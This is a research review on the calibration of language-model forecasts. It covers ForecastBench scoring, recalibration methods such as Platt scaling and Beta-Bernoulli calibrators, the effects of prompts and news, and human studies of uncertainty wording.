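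Overall, 22.5% of the Wikipedia questions resolve yes, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored about 58. The difference between 58 and 86 comes from knowing what kind of regularity each question depends on, and the label "Wikipedia" gives no information about that.

Questions under other subject labels vary just as much. Half of the 40 questions on armed conflict asked whether some kind of violence or unrest, such as deaths in Finland, would rise to more than ten times its usual level within a month. None of these resolved yes. The other half asked only whether events would increase at all, and a quarter of those resolved yes. Among the 36 economic series from FRED, Murphy judges that about eight follow persistent trends, 18 wander more or less at random and the rest are somewhere in between. A model that used one level of caution for all questions about war,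 or for all questions about the economy, would be too cautious or not cautious enough on many of them.

Murphy also measured how far the scores depended on the question and how far on the method. The model behind this calculation is

score = overall average + effect of the method + effect of the question + remainder

The question accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores and the choice of method for less than 3%, with a remainder of 35.1%. The question's share reflects more than predictability, because when an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, every method scores badly and the calculation counts that question as hard. The calculation also doesn't show how much of the question's share is due to its subject, which is the figure needed here.

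### A ceiling on confidence

Murphy's instructions require the model to keep probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and to be more uncertain as the forecast period gets longer. Both rules are sensible for a tournament, where a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives a heavy penalty. But they mean that some of the system's hedging comes from the prompt rather than the question.

The ceiling would barely affect the scores. Giving 5% to an event that can't happen adds 0.0025 to that question's Brier score, and a system that did this on every vaccine question would still score very well. But the ceiling would make the forecasts much less useful to users. A model under this rule would have to give next year's eclipse a 95% chance of happening, the same as it would give a swimming record that might fall next month, and the user couldn't tell which of the two was in doubt.

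### French temperatures

All of the DBnomics questions in ForecastBench ask whether the average temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a future date than on the day the forecast is due. They are the largest set of physical questions in any of these studies, and a good test of whether a model is more confident when the season makes the answer more predictable. A day in January will usually be colder than one in October, but a day next week could easily be warmer or colder than today.

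Murphy's system doesn't use the language model's judgement for them. It relies on a simple count. For a question about 24 January, a program takes every reading from that station within ten days of 24 January in earlier years, usually about 270 in all, and finds how many were above the temperature to beat:

Probability = (number of warmer readings + 1) ÷ (number of readings + 2)

If 27 of 270 past readings were warmer, the forecast is 28/272, or about 10%. Murphy also gave the temperature records directly to the language model, but the count did better.

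On its own, the count scored 59.1 on the Brier Index over 119 dates. An earlier language-model system from Cassi AI, the company that later led ForecastBench's market questions, scored 51.0, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. A score for the whole group doesn't show whether Cassi's system hedged near 50% when the season justified much more confidence, or made confident forecasts and was often wrong.

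Some of the difficulty may come from outdated facts rather than misplaced confidence. The question file quotes a temperature from ten days before forecasts are due. For the Mont-de-Marsan station in October 2025, this was 14.4°C, but the threshold was the temperature on the due date, 11.7°C. A system that didn't look up the newer reading would have used the wrong threshold, and careful hedging would not have corrected that.

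The forty weather questions also provide much less evidence than forty independent questions would. They cover 29 stations but only two starting dates, and the stations' daily temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93. Part of that correlation comes from the seasons, which all the stations share. But even if the correlation between forecast errors were only 0.5, the 20 stations in one round would be equivalent to about two independent ones, by the formula that Grimmer and colleagues give for House seats. In Murphy's count, 95% of the October temperature questions and 80% of the November ones resolved yes, as one would expect if most of France warmed up together.

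### What the correction for each source measures

Murphy's only direct remark about confidence and subject comes in brackets, where it explains why the system corrects its forecasts separately for each source. The model tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on DBnomics ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model should hedge more on Polymarket's mostly social questions and less on DBnomics' weather questions, but the evidence behind the remark is thin.

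The correction works on the log-odds of each forecast:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b + δ

This is Le's formula for market prices with an extra shift δ for each source. The slope a and the general shift b are the same for every source. The shift δ moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, towards yes or towards no. With a = 1, b = 0 and δ = −0.4, a forecast of 70% becomes 61%, which is less confident, and a forecast of 30% becomes 22%, which is more confident.

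δ therefore shows whether a system predicted yes too often or too rarely on a source. It measures overconfidence only if nearly all the forecasts lie on the same side of 50%. That may be roughly true of Polymarket, where only about 11% of the 126 questions resolved yes. It is unlikely to be true of temperatures, which may be expected to rise or fall depending on the date. To measure overconfidence by source, Murphy would have had to fit a separate slope for each one, as Le did for each subject in the market study. Murphy also doesn't report the fitted values, so readers can't tell how large the corrections were.

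The remark may not describe the language model's confidence. In the main system, a formula produces the DBnomics forecasts from a count of past temperatures, without using the language model. If those forecasts were too cautious, the formula was the cause.

Without search, tools, market prices or base rates, Murphy's language model scored 52.0 on the data-series questions. A single correction for all sources raised this only to 52.5, but adding a separate shift for each source raised it to 57.5. So the model seems to have leaned too far towards yes on some sources and too far towards no on others, and these errors largely cancelled out when Murphy pooled the sources. The full system had much less to correct. Its score rose from 61.8 to 62.3, and that gain could be due to chance.

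Even the large gain may be exaggerated. Murphy fitted the correction for each question on all the other questions, to avoid using the question's own answer. But for a weather station near Bordeaux, those include questions about neighbouring stations on the same days. If the whole region turned warmer, the neighbours' answers could build that warming into the correction for Bordeaux, which is close to using Bordeaux's own answer. Questions about shares that rise and fall together have the same problem.

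### The missing comparison

No published study appears to match physical and social questions for difficulty and then compare a model's confidence on them. Nobody seems to have scored language models systematically on earthquakes or the times of eclipses, either. The existing evidence consists of Nel's nine questions on climate and weather, Lu's mixed category of environment and energy, and two rounds of questions on French temperatures.

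With so few questions, researchers could miss even a large difference. Lu's standard errors imply that GPT-4.1's Brier scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 0.25. If Claude's scores varied as much, the 0.057 gap between its scores on elections and weather has a standard error of about 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, researchers would need about 390 independent questions on each subject.

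A test of calibration would need fewer forecasts. If a language model's calibration differed between politics and weather as much as that of the market prices in Le's study, about 60 independent forecasts near 75% on each subject would usually be enough to detect the difference. In Nel's data, Claude made 24 forecasts between 70% and 80% across all subjects.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal difficulty. Market prices are convenient, but in Le's data the same price corresponded to different probabilities in politics and in weather. Long-run frequencies are safer where they exist. For example, researchers could pair a temperature that a town exceeds on 70% of July days with a type of parliamentary vote that governments have won 70% of the time, and check whether the model expresses equal confidence in both.

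For some physical questions, researchers could check a model's confidence without waiting for the outcome. The chance of a magnitude-7 earthquake somewhere in the world in the next week follows closely from the long-run rate, so they could compare the model's estimate with that rate. If the rate implies 25%, an estimate of 90% is wrong whether or not an earthquake happens that week. Judging a forecaster by outcomes is slow because luck affects them, and this comparison avoids that problem. It rarely works for elections, where nobody knows the true chance.

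Eclipses need a different kind of test because tables of future eclipses are widely available, so a model that gives the right date may have memorized it. In that case, its confidence concerns its memory rather than the orbits. The fairest comparison is with a social date that is also fixed in advance and easy to look up, such as the date of the next American presidential election. A model should be able to give both dates with more than 95% confidence.

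## Why models hedge and what changes it

Scores by subject can't show why a model hedged, because the questions differ from subject to subject. Researchers learn more when they keep the questions the same and change what the model is told, what it can look up or how it was trained.

### The pull towards 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a forecasting system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models hedge too much, often giving a probability of 60% when the evidence supports about 85%. Even when the outcome is certain, a model may give 95% on the grounds that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe".

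Neither of the two records of o3's reasoning printed as examples clearly shows too much caution. One question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would gain value over a month. The record includes the fact that the index rises in about 61% of months, and o3's answer was 60%. The index did rise, but a single outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low.

The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August 2024. The record had stood for over 14 years, and the model used this to estimate a risk of about 0.13% a week that someone would break it. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. But the forecast month included the Paris Olympics, and swimmers tend to break records at major meets, so a 3% risk was reasonable. Scores across many forecasts are better evidence of hedging than either example.

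Alur and colleagues think the habit of hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people dislike a confident mistake more than a vague answer, the model learns to be vague.

This is plausible, but Alur and colleagues don't test it. A direct test would compare one model's forecasts before and after the training. OpenAI made a similar comparison using multiple-choice exam questions in its GPT-4 technical report (2023), and found that the model's probabilities were well calibrated before the training and less so afterwards. Human approval could also have the opposite effect, since people may prefer answers that sound confident. That would fit the earlier finding that models mostly give confidence levels between 80% and 100%.

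### Stretching probabilities outward

The AIA Forecaster's remedy for hedging is a form of Platt scaling, which applies the recalibration slope as a correction. With p for the model's forecast and a for the slope:

Stretched forecast = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Alur and colleagues set the exponent a to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, and raising 1.5 to the power of 1.73 gives odds of about 2.02, or a forecast of 67%. Similarly, 85% becomes 95%, and 95% becomes 99.4%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. If a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the stretch makes it worse. For example, a 40% forecast for an event that then happens becomes 33%.

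Stretching the system's probabilities away from 50% improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt to reduce the hedging, with little success.

Stretching also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions, with a best slope of 1.72. Nobody trained the superforecasters on human approval, so their caution must have another cause, probably averaging. A median or mean of several forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, as with the two people who each have separate evidence for 70%. The figure √3 comes from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2022) about combining many experts' forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's best slope was higher, at 2.27, so the model may add some hedging of its own.

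A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same stretch to forecasts by GPT-5.1 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They don't explain why, but they used a newer model and newer questions than the earlier test, withheld the market prices that the AIA Forecaster had received, and told the model that the scoring would penalise overconfidence.

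The most likely explanation is that they stretched single forecasts instead of an average of ten. (One appendix calls the forecasts an ensemble mean, but their score before stretching matches that of single runs, not the ten-run average's 0.1417.) A single run contains random error, and stretching magnifies it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model's forecast is 60% on some runs and 80% on others. Stretching turns the 80% into 92%, which increases the error from 10 points to 22.

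GPT-5.1 also appears to have been more erratic than o3, since averaging ten runs improved its Brier score by 0.0100, compared with 0.0042 for o3. These gains imply that a single GPT-5.1 run typically differed from the model's average forecast by about 10 percentage points, and a single o3 run by about 7. Yuan and colleagues didn't try a gentler slope or stretch the ten-run average, which would have been the obvious test.

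### What instructions can do

Telling a model to be less confident or more rigorous helps surprisingly little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions under 38 prompts. The table compares a few of the added instructions with a plain request for a probability. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

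| Added instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.4 points | – |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The warning about overconfidence changed almost nothing, so the similar warning in the GPT-5.1 prompt is less likely to be the reason stretching failed there. However, GPT-5.1 is a much newer model and may follow such advice better.

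Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability and revising it in proportion to the strength of each piece of evidence. It's a good method, but asking for it made the forecasts bolder and clearly less accurate. Moving a forecast away from 50% improves it only if the move is in the right direction. Step-by-step reasoning also made the forecasts bolder, with a small gain in accuracy that may be due to chance. The gain from base rates may also be due to chance.

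Schoenegger and colleagues also report that forecasts were closer to 50% on questions from FRED, Yahoo Finance and DBnomics than on those from Metaculus, Wikipedia and Polymarket. The first group covers interest rates, share prices and French temperatures, and its questions are typically about whether a number will be higher on a later date. So these models hedged most on a mixture of physical and social questions that had the same form. Schoenegger and colleagues don't give the size of the difference, and each source contributed only a few of the 100 questions.

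### Adding news and market prices

Information changes forecasts far more than instructions do. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on live prediction-market questions with and without its search tool, hiding the market prices both times. On the 64 questions that closed within about a week, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, so it must often have been confident and wrong. Stretching its forecasts away from 50% may have made this worse, if the system did so in both conditions.

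A model that expresses roughly the same confidence however much information it has will be overconfident when it has little and underconfident when it has a lot. This helps explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was too extreme on Nel's Kalshi questions, which it answered from memory, while the AIA Forecaster was too cautious when it could search and averaged ten forecasts.

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a test that gives every model the same news summaries and Kalshi prices. The table shows five of the 23 models they tested on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. It excludes forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved.

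| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All five models were better calibrated than the prices they saw, but only GPT-5 had a better Brier score. Sports made up 76% of the events and politics 7%, so these results are little evidence about elections and almost none about physical predictions.

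Yang and colleagues then varied what the models could see for 100 of the events. Forecasts were worst with neither news nor prices and best with both. They were nearly as good with prices alone, but adding news made their quality more consistent. News helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, perhaps because political events are more open to interpretation.

Yang and colleagues also found that models were more cautious than the market when prices implied near certainty. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave a probability close to 100% even when the price was close to a dollar. However, the comparison includes only contracts that resolved yes, and on those a higher forecast always looks better. If 100 contracts cost 95 cents each and 85 of them pay out, a model that gives each one an 85% chance is exactly right. On a chart of only the 85 winners, its forecasts would look ten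 points too low. To find out whether the models' caution was a mistake, Yang and colleagues would have to include the contracts that resolved no.

They attribute the caution to the news the models read, but this comparison doesn't show that either, because the models had the news in every case.

Another of their experiments suggests that whether a model remembers a fact depends more on the fact's form than on its subject. They asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before the end of their training data. The models recalled both weather and politics poorly and produced many false memories. The weather questions were about facts such as Miami's highest temperature on one day in August 2023, and the political ones were often about President Biden's approval rating on a given date. Both are numbers that change daily and few texts repeat.

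### When news makes a forecast worse

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) 150 questions from the first half of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts. The questions covered six subjects, none of them physical, with 25 questions on each. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

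| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 64% without news to 62% with it. The changes within individual subjects were larger but uncertain, because all four models answered the same 25 questions.

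Accuracy is the safer measure here because at least some of the published Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly. If its probabilities matched its answers, its Brier score couldn't have been above 0.34, yet the published figure is 0.40. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, so the discrepancy may come from the same mix-up as in Nel's study.

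In one example, recent headlines reversed a correct forecast. The question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, a model put the chance at 34% and answered no. After reading about record highs and optimistic analysts, it raised the chance to 54% and answered yes. The index finished below 6,050. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning too much weight on the latest news. But 54% was a reasonable forecast. The model had not known the level of the index until it read in the news that it was near 6,000, and on 12 June the index closed only about five points short of the target.

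Karkar and Chopra's example of a rumour is weaker than they suggest. The question, from April 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They did not, and in May the two governments agreed to cut them. Karkar and Chopra write that speculation in the press turned the model's correct no into a wrong yes, but in the record they print, the model's probability rises from 12% to 42% and the answer stays no. The news extracts also included the fact that some American tariffs had already reached 145%, which made a rise above 150% much easier to imagine.

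A clearer failure came from a question about when applications would open for a research programme called MATS. The extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model started answering about the trucking show instead and lowered its forecast from 58% to 35%, although the correct answer was yes. Hedging more would have reduced the error, but the main problem was that the model had answered a different question.

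### Training for calibration

Developers can also train a model on outcomes instead of approval. The model forecasts many questions whose answers are known, and a program scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule, regardless of how the answer sounds. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to good scores. One common reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. False confidence therefore lowers the score a lot, as does needless vagueness over many questions.

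Dai, Teehan and colleagues tested two such models, both based on Alibaba's Qwen3, in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). Future-as-a-label learned from the logarithmic reward, and OpenForecaster learned from a combination of accuracy and the Brier score. The main test used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and a second used 3,208 from Kalshi.

The table also includes two corrections that leave the original model unchanged. One is Platt scaling, with a slope and shift fitted to earlier Metaculus and Polymarket questions. The other is Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. "Error" means expected calibration error.

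| Forecasts | Main test: Brier | Main test: error | Kalshi: Brier | Kalshi: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label (trained Qwen3-32B) | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-32B with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B with Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
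| OpenForecaster (trained Qwen3-8B) | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B with Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-8B with Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

The original models were overconfident, so here the corrections had to make them more cautious. Training on outcomes worked well in the main test, but on Kalshi, Future-as-a-label did worse than the model it came from, and Platt scaling made calibration worse for both models. A level of confidence that suits one set of questions won't suit the other, because the Kalshi questions were much harder. Future-as-a-label was on the right side of 50% for 83% of the questions in the main test but only 61% on Kalshi.

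The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast. It doesn't produce a single probability. It produces a curve that shows how plausible each probability from 0% to 100% is, built from Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is

α ÷ (α + β)

A beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2 has the same average, 60%, as one with parameters 30 and 20, but its standard deviation is 20 points rather than 7. The average serves as the forecast, and the width of the curve is meant to represent how little is known about the probability.

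Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator how wide the curve should be, because a wide curve and a narrow one can give an event the same 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on people's forecasts, using the spread of individual predictions on Metaculus and how much the price had moved over time on Polymarket. Forecasts with wider curves tended to be worse, and the width predicted error much better than the models' own statements of confidence did.

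Much of what the calibrator learns seems to concern the type of question. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, without the original forecast, it scored 0.140 in the main test, compared with 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4's own forecasts. Claude's forecasts better distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but the small calibrator model presumably had better estimates of how often each kind of question resolves yes.

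### Why one correction can't suit every subject

The model in the earlier example gives an 80% chance to 100 political events, of which 90 happen, and to 100 weather events, of which 70 happen. Its opposite errors cancel out, so a single slope fitted to all 200 forecasts would be 1 and change nothing. The table shows the Brier scores with no correction, with the AIA Forecaster's stretch, and with a separate slope for each subject.

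| Correction | Politics | Weather | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (both stay at 80%) | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.160 |
| Slope of 1.73 for both (both become 92%) | 0.090 | 0.257 | 0.174 |
| Slopes of 1.58 and 0.61 (90% and 70%) | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.150 |

Moving all of a model's probabilities further from 50% improves its political forecasts but harms its weather forecasts more. A single recalibration slope can't correct both, because it changes every 80% to the same new number, whatever the question is about.

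None of these studies fits a separate slope for each subject. Alur and colleagues use one slope for all questions, as do Yuan and colleagues. Murphy's correction, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also describes, uses one slope but a separate shift for each source of questions. It penalizes large shifts, which keeps a source with few questions from getting an extreme correction.

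The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes the question as input, so it could in principle learn opposite corrections for politics and weather. But Dai and colleagues excluded weather, sports and cryptocurrency from their data as too hard to model, and they don't report results by subject. Nobody has yet shown that such a calibrator would make a model more confident about one subject and less confident about another.

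### Company rules on election answers

Some of the caution chatbots show about elections comes from company rules that apply no matter how close the race is. Ahead of the 2024 elections, Google restricted the election questions its chatbot would answer and sent users to its search engine instead. When Americans asked ChatGPT for the results that November, OpenAI had it direct them to news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The companies had good reasons, since a chatbot that names the wrong winner on election day can mislead millions of people.

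Refusal rates also differ between models that face the same questions. In Schoenegger and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave no forecast in 4.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 0.8%. The events were equally uncertain for both, so the difference must come from the models. The difference isn't specific to elections, though, and 38% of all the refusals were responses to a prompt that invited the models to abstain.

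Asking a model about an election that isn't in doubt can help show whether it hedges because of a rule or because the outcome is uncertain. The District of Columbia has voted for the Democrat in every presidential election since its first in 1964. Even a model that is unsure who will win the presidency in 2028 should give the Democrats well over a 95% chance of winning there. If it declines to forecast either the District or the national race and uses the same words for both, it is probably following a rule. If it answers for the District and gives something near 50% for the national race, its caution about the national race reflects the odds.

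The distinction matters because the two kinds of caution call for different responses from users. Someone told that a model doesn't forecast elections can look up a prediction market price or a published forecast, but someone told that the race is too close to call may stop looking, even if every forecaster has one party far ahead.

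## What hedging words convey and whether a model should state its grounds

A forecaster can say "I am 90% sure that it will rain" or "there is a 90% chance that it will rain". Both sentences give the same probability, but the first expresses uncertainty as a lack of knowledge and the second as chance in the world. If people notice this difference, a model could use its wording to tell readers which kind of uncertainty it means.

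### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, ran six studies on whether people distinguish the two forms. They first collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from the New York Times of 2008 and 2009, some with "sure", "confident" or "certain" and others with "chance", "likely" or "probability". Speakers used the "chance" group for 71% of future events, but for only about 45% of past and present ones, which somebody could in principle already know. They used it for 94% of predictions that came from a calculation, compared with 51% of those that came from intuition or gave no source.

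The newspaper sample also allows a rough comparison of social and physical subjects. Speakers used words from the "sure" group 42% of the time about people and 29% of the time about things. Part of that gap comes from statements about what someone thinks or wants, which used "sure" words 69% of the time. Statements about what people do, which is what social predictions concern, used them 38% of the time. So most statements about both human behaviour and the physical world used "chance" words.

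In another study, 154 students chose which of the two forms sounded more natural for events such as getting good grades or the existence of intelligent life on other planets. They also rated how knowable and how random each event was. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for knowability made them only about three percentage points more likely to choose "sure". Whether the event concerned the student personally had about as much effect as moving from one end of that scale to the other. Students also preferred "sure" for events they expected to happen. The average probability they gave was 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance". A listener therefore can't infer much about the kind of uncertainty from "sure", because the speaker may just expect the event to happen.

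The choice of words can also affect the judgement itself. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to estimate whether a friend had worn a cap to yesterday's lecture. Each student received one fact about their own memory of the lecture and one about how often the friend wears a cap. About half completed the sentence "I am __% sure" and the rest "there is a __% chance". The average answers didn't differ reliably, but students gave more weight to the memory when stating how sure they were, and more weight to the friend's habits when stating the chance. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models react in the same way. If they do, researchers who want forecasts should ask for the chance of an event, since that would give base rates more weight.

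People also give more extreme probabilities when they think of an event as knowable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games and found that they were more cautious when reminded that a game was one of several. Fans who read that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average. Fans who read that the teams would meet on three dates, including 21 March, gave the Bulls 63% for that same game. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that more extreme forecasts can better separate events that happen from those that don't, but tend to be less well calibrated.

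### What listeners infer

People notice the difference between the two forms when they see them side by side. In one study by Ülkümen and colleagues, students read that Colin was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament, while Shane thought there was "a 70% chance" that he would. They then judged which man was thinking about his own skill and which was thinking about the skill of all the players. Over ten such pairs, the students matched the reasons to the speakers as predicted 7.8 times on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

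In an ordinary weather forecast, the choice between "sure" and "chance" barely changes what people think the speaker is considering. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, showed 192 people eight sentences that all gave an 80% probability of rain tomorrow. People rated whether the speaker was thinking about today's signs or about how often it rains after such signs. Replacing "sure" or "certain" with "chance" or "probability" moved the ratings by only 0.13 on a four-point scale. Replacing "I am" or "I think" with "It is" or "There is" made the forecast seem more objective, by about one point on a separate four-point scale.

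The psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen studied personal and impersonal statements of uncertainty in five experiments in 2016. In one, people judged how high a probability had to be before they would advise a patient to take a new treatment. *“I am uncertain” vs “It is uncertain”* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) reports that the threshold was 60% for an impersonal statement but about 69% for a personal one such as "I am 69% certain". Speakers who used impersonal statements also seemed more knowledgeable, according to a summary in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*.

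Løhre and Teigen (2023) tested how people judge leaders who admit uncertainty about a decision. Leaders who said "It is uncertain" seemed more competent than those who said "I am uncertain", by a little under half a standard deviation. But in *External and internal uncertainty and the confidence heuristic* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020), people accepted "I am uncertain" from leaders who wanted to postpone a decision and gather more information. This is sensible, because more information helps only if the uncertainty comes from a lack of it.

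The speaker's status matters too. Juanchich and colleagues found that experts seemed more knowledgeable when they used the personal form, while laypeople seemed more knowledgeable when they used the impersonal one. It isn't clear which group readers would put a language model in. If they treat it like a layperson or a manager, training on human approval could teach the model to write "it is uncertain" even when the problem is that the model lacks a fact.

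### Do models' hedges match their uncertainty?

In small models without special training, hedges have almost nothing to do with internal uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, asked three open models factual questions many times. They define a model's confidence C in an answer as the share of its other answers that don't contradict it. The decisiveness D of the answer is the probability that people associate with its wording. For an answer that makes a single claim:

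Faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

One of their questions is who pushed Big Bird. If half of a model's answers name Elmo, C is 0.5. A flat statement that Elmo did it has a D of 1, so it scores 0.5, while "possibly Elmo" would score close to 1. Eikema and colleagues average the scores over all levels of confidence, so that a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5. The three models scored 0.52 or 0.53. A prompt that asked them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59.

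Training helped much more. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, gave each answer a hedge that matched how far the answers agreed, and trained the models on the hedged answers. When they worked the hedge into the sentence, the scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79.

This method suits facts better than forecasts. A model that gives Labour a 60% chance of winning but names it as the winner every time would learn to write that a Labour victory is "certain". For forecasts, developers would have to base the hedge on the event's probability instead.

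The best current models can convert such a probability into suitable words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for putting the likelihood phrases in the right order and always chose the same phrase for the same input. It scored 0.37 for firmness, and no other model did better. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" however widely the estimates were spread.

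The firmness scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A model loses points for leaving phrases unused, and under one version of this penalty, a model that used only two of the seven in perfect order would score 0.36. All the estimates were also fairly firm. For an event with a probability of about 75%, the standard deviation ranged from about 6 percentage points in the loosest set to 1.4 in the tightest, and it isn't obvious that "highly uncertain" describes either. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

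A model's apparent certainty can also depend on whether it expresses doubt through words, refusals or numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, puzzles about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of the 450 puzzles, the clues left more than one box possible. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it completed a sentence in words ("The pencil is..." or "The pencil might be..."), 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating task may have confused it, since the prompt asked for confidence in an answer it had not yet given.

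Mazzaccara and colleagues then found 20 features, patterns of activity inside the model, that make words such as "might" more likely. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 answers whose wording was wrongly certain and 30 of 82 that should have been "I don't know", but only one of the 241 scores. So in this model, hedging words and refusals depend partly on the same features, which have very little influence on the scores. Larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

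Models understand other people's hedges better than they choose their own. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), seven of ten models converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers much as people do. But their numbers also depended on whether the statement was true, even though the task was to judge how sure the speaker was. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that five commercial models hedged differently depending on the subject and the course of the conversation. Some models' expressed confidence matched the correctness of their answers perfectly, while others tended to sound surer when they were wrong.

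No published study appears to test whether models choose correctly between "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance". Ülkümen and colleagues left machine predictions out of their newspaper sample. A simple test would ask a model to choose between the two forms for a coin that someone has already tossed and covered, and for one that nobody has tossed yet. The same test could use an election held after the model's training data end and another due next year. A model that follows the human pattern should choose "sure" more often for events that have already happened.

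### How readers respond to a model's hedges

Hedges can make people rely less on wrong answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom could consult a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance. This fits Løhre and Teigen's finding that people demand a higher probability from a personal statement than from an impersonal one.

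Long answers have the opposite effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read models' explanations of their answers to factual questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. A forecast with three paragraphs of fluent argument may therefore sound more certain than its stated 60%.

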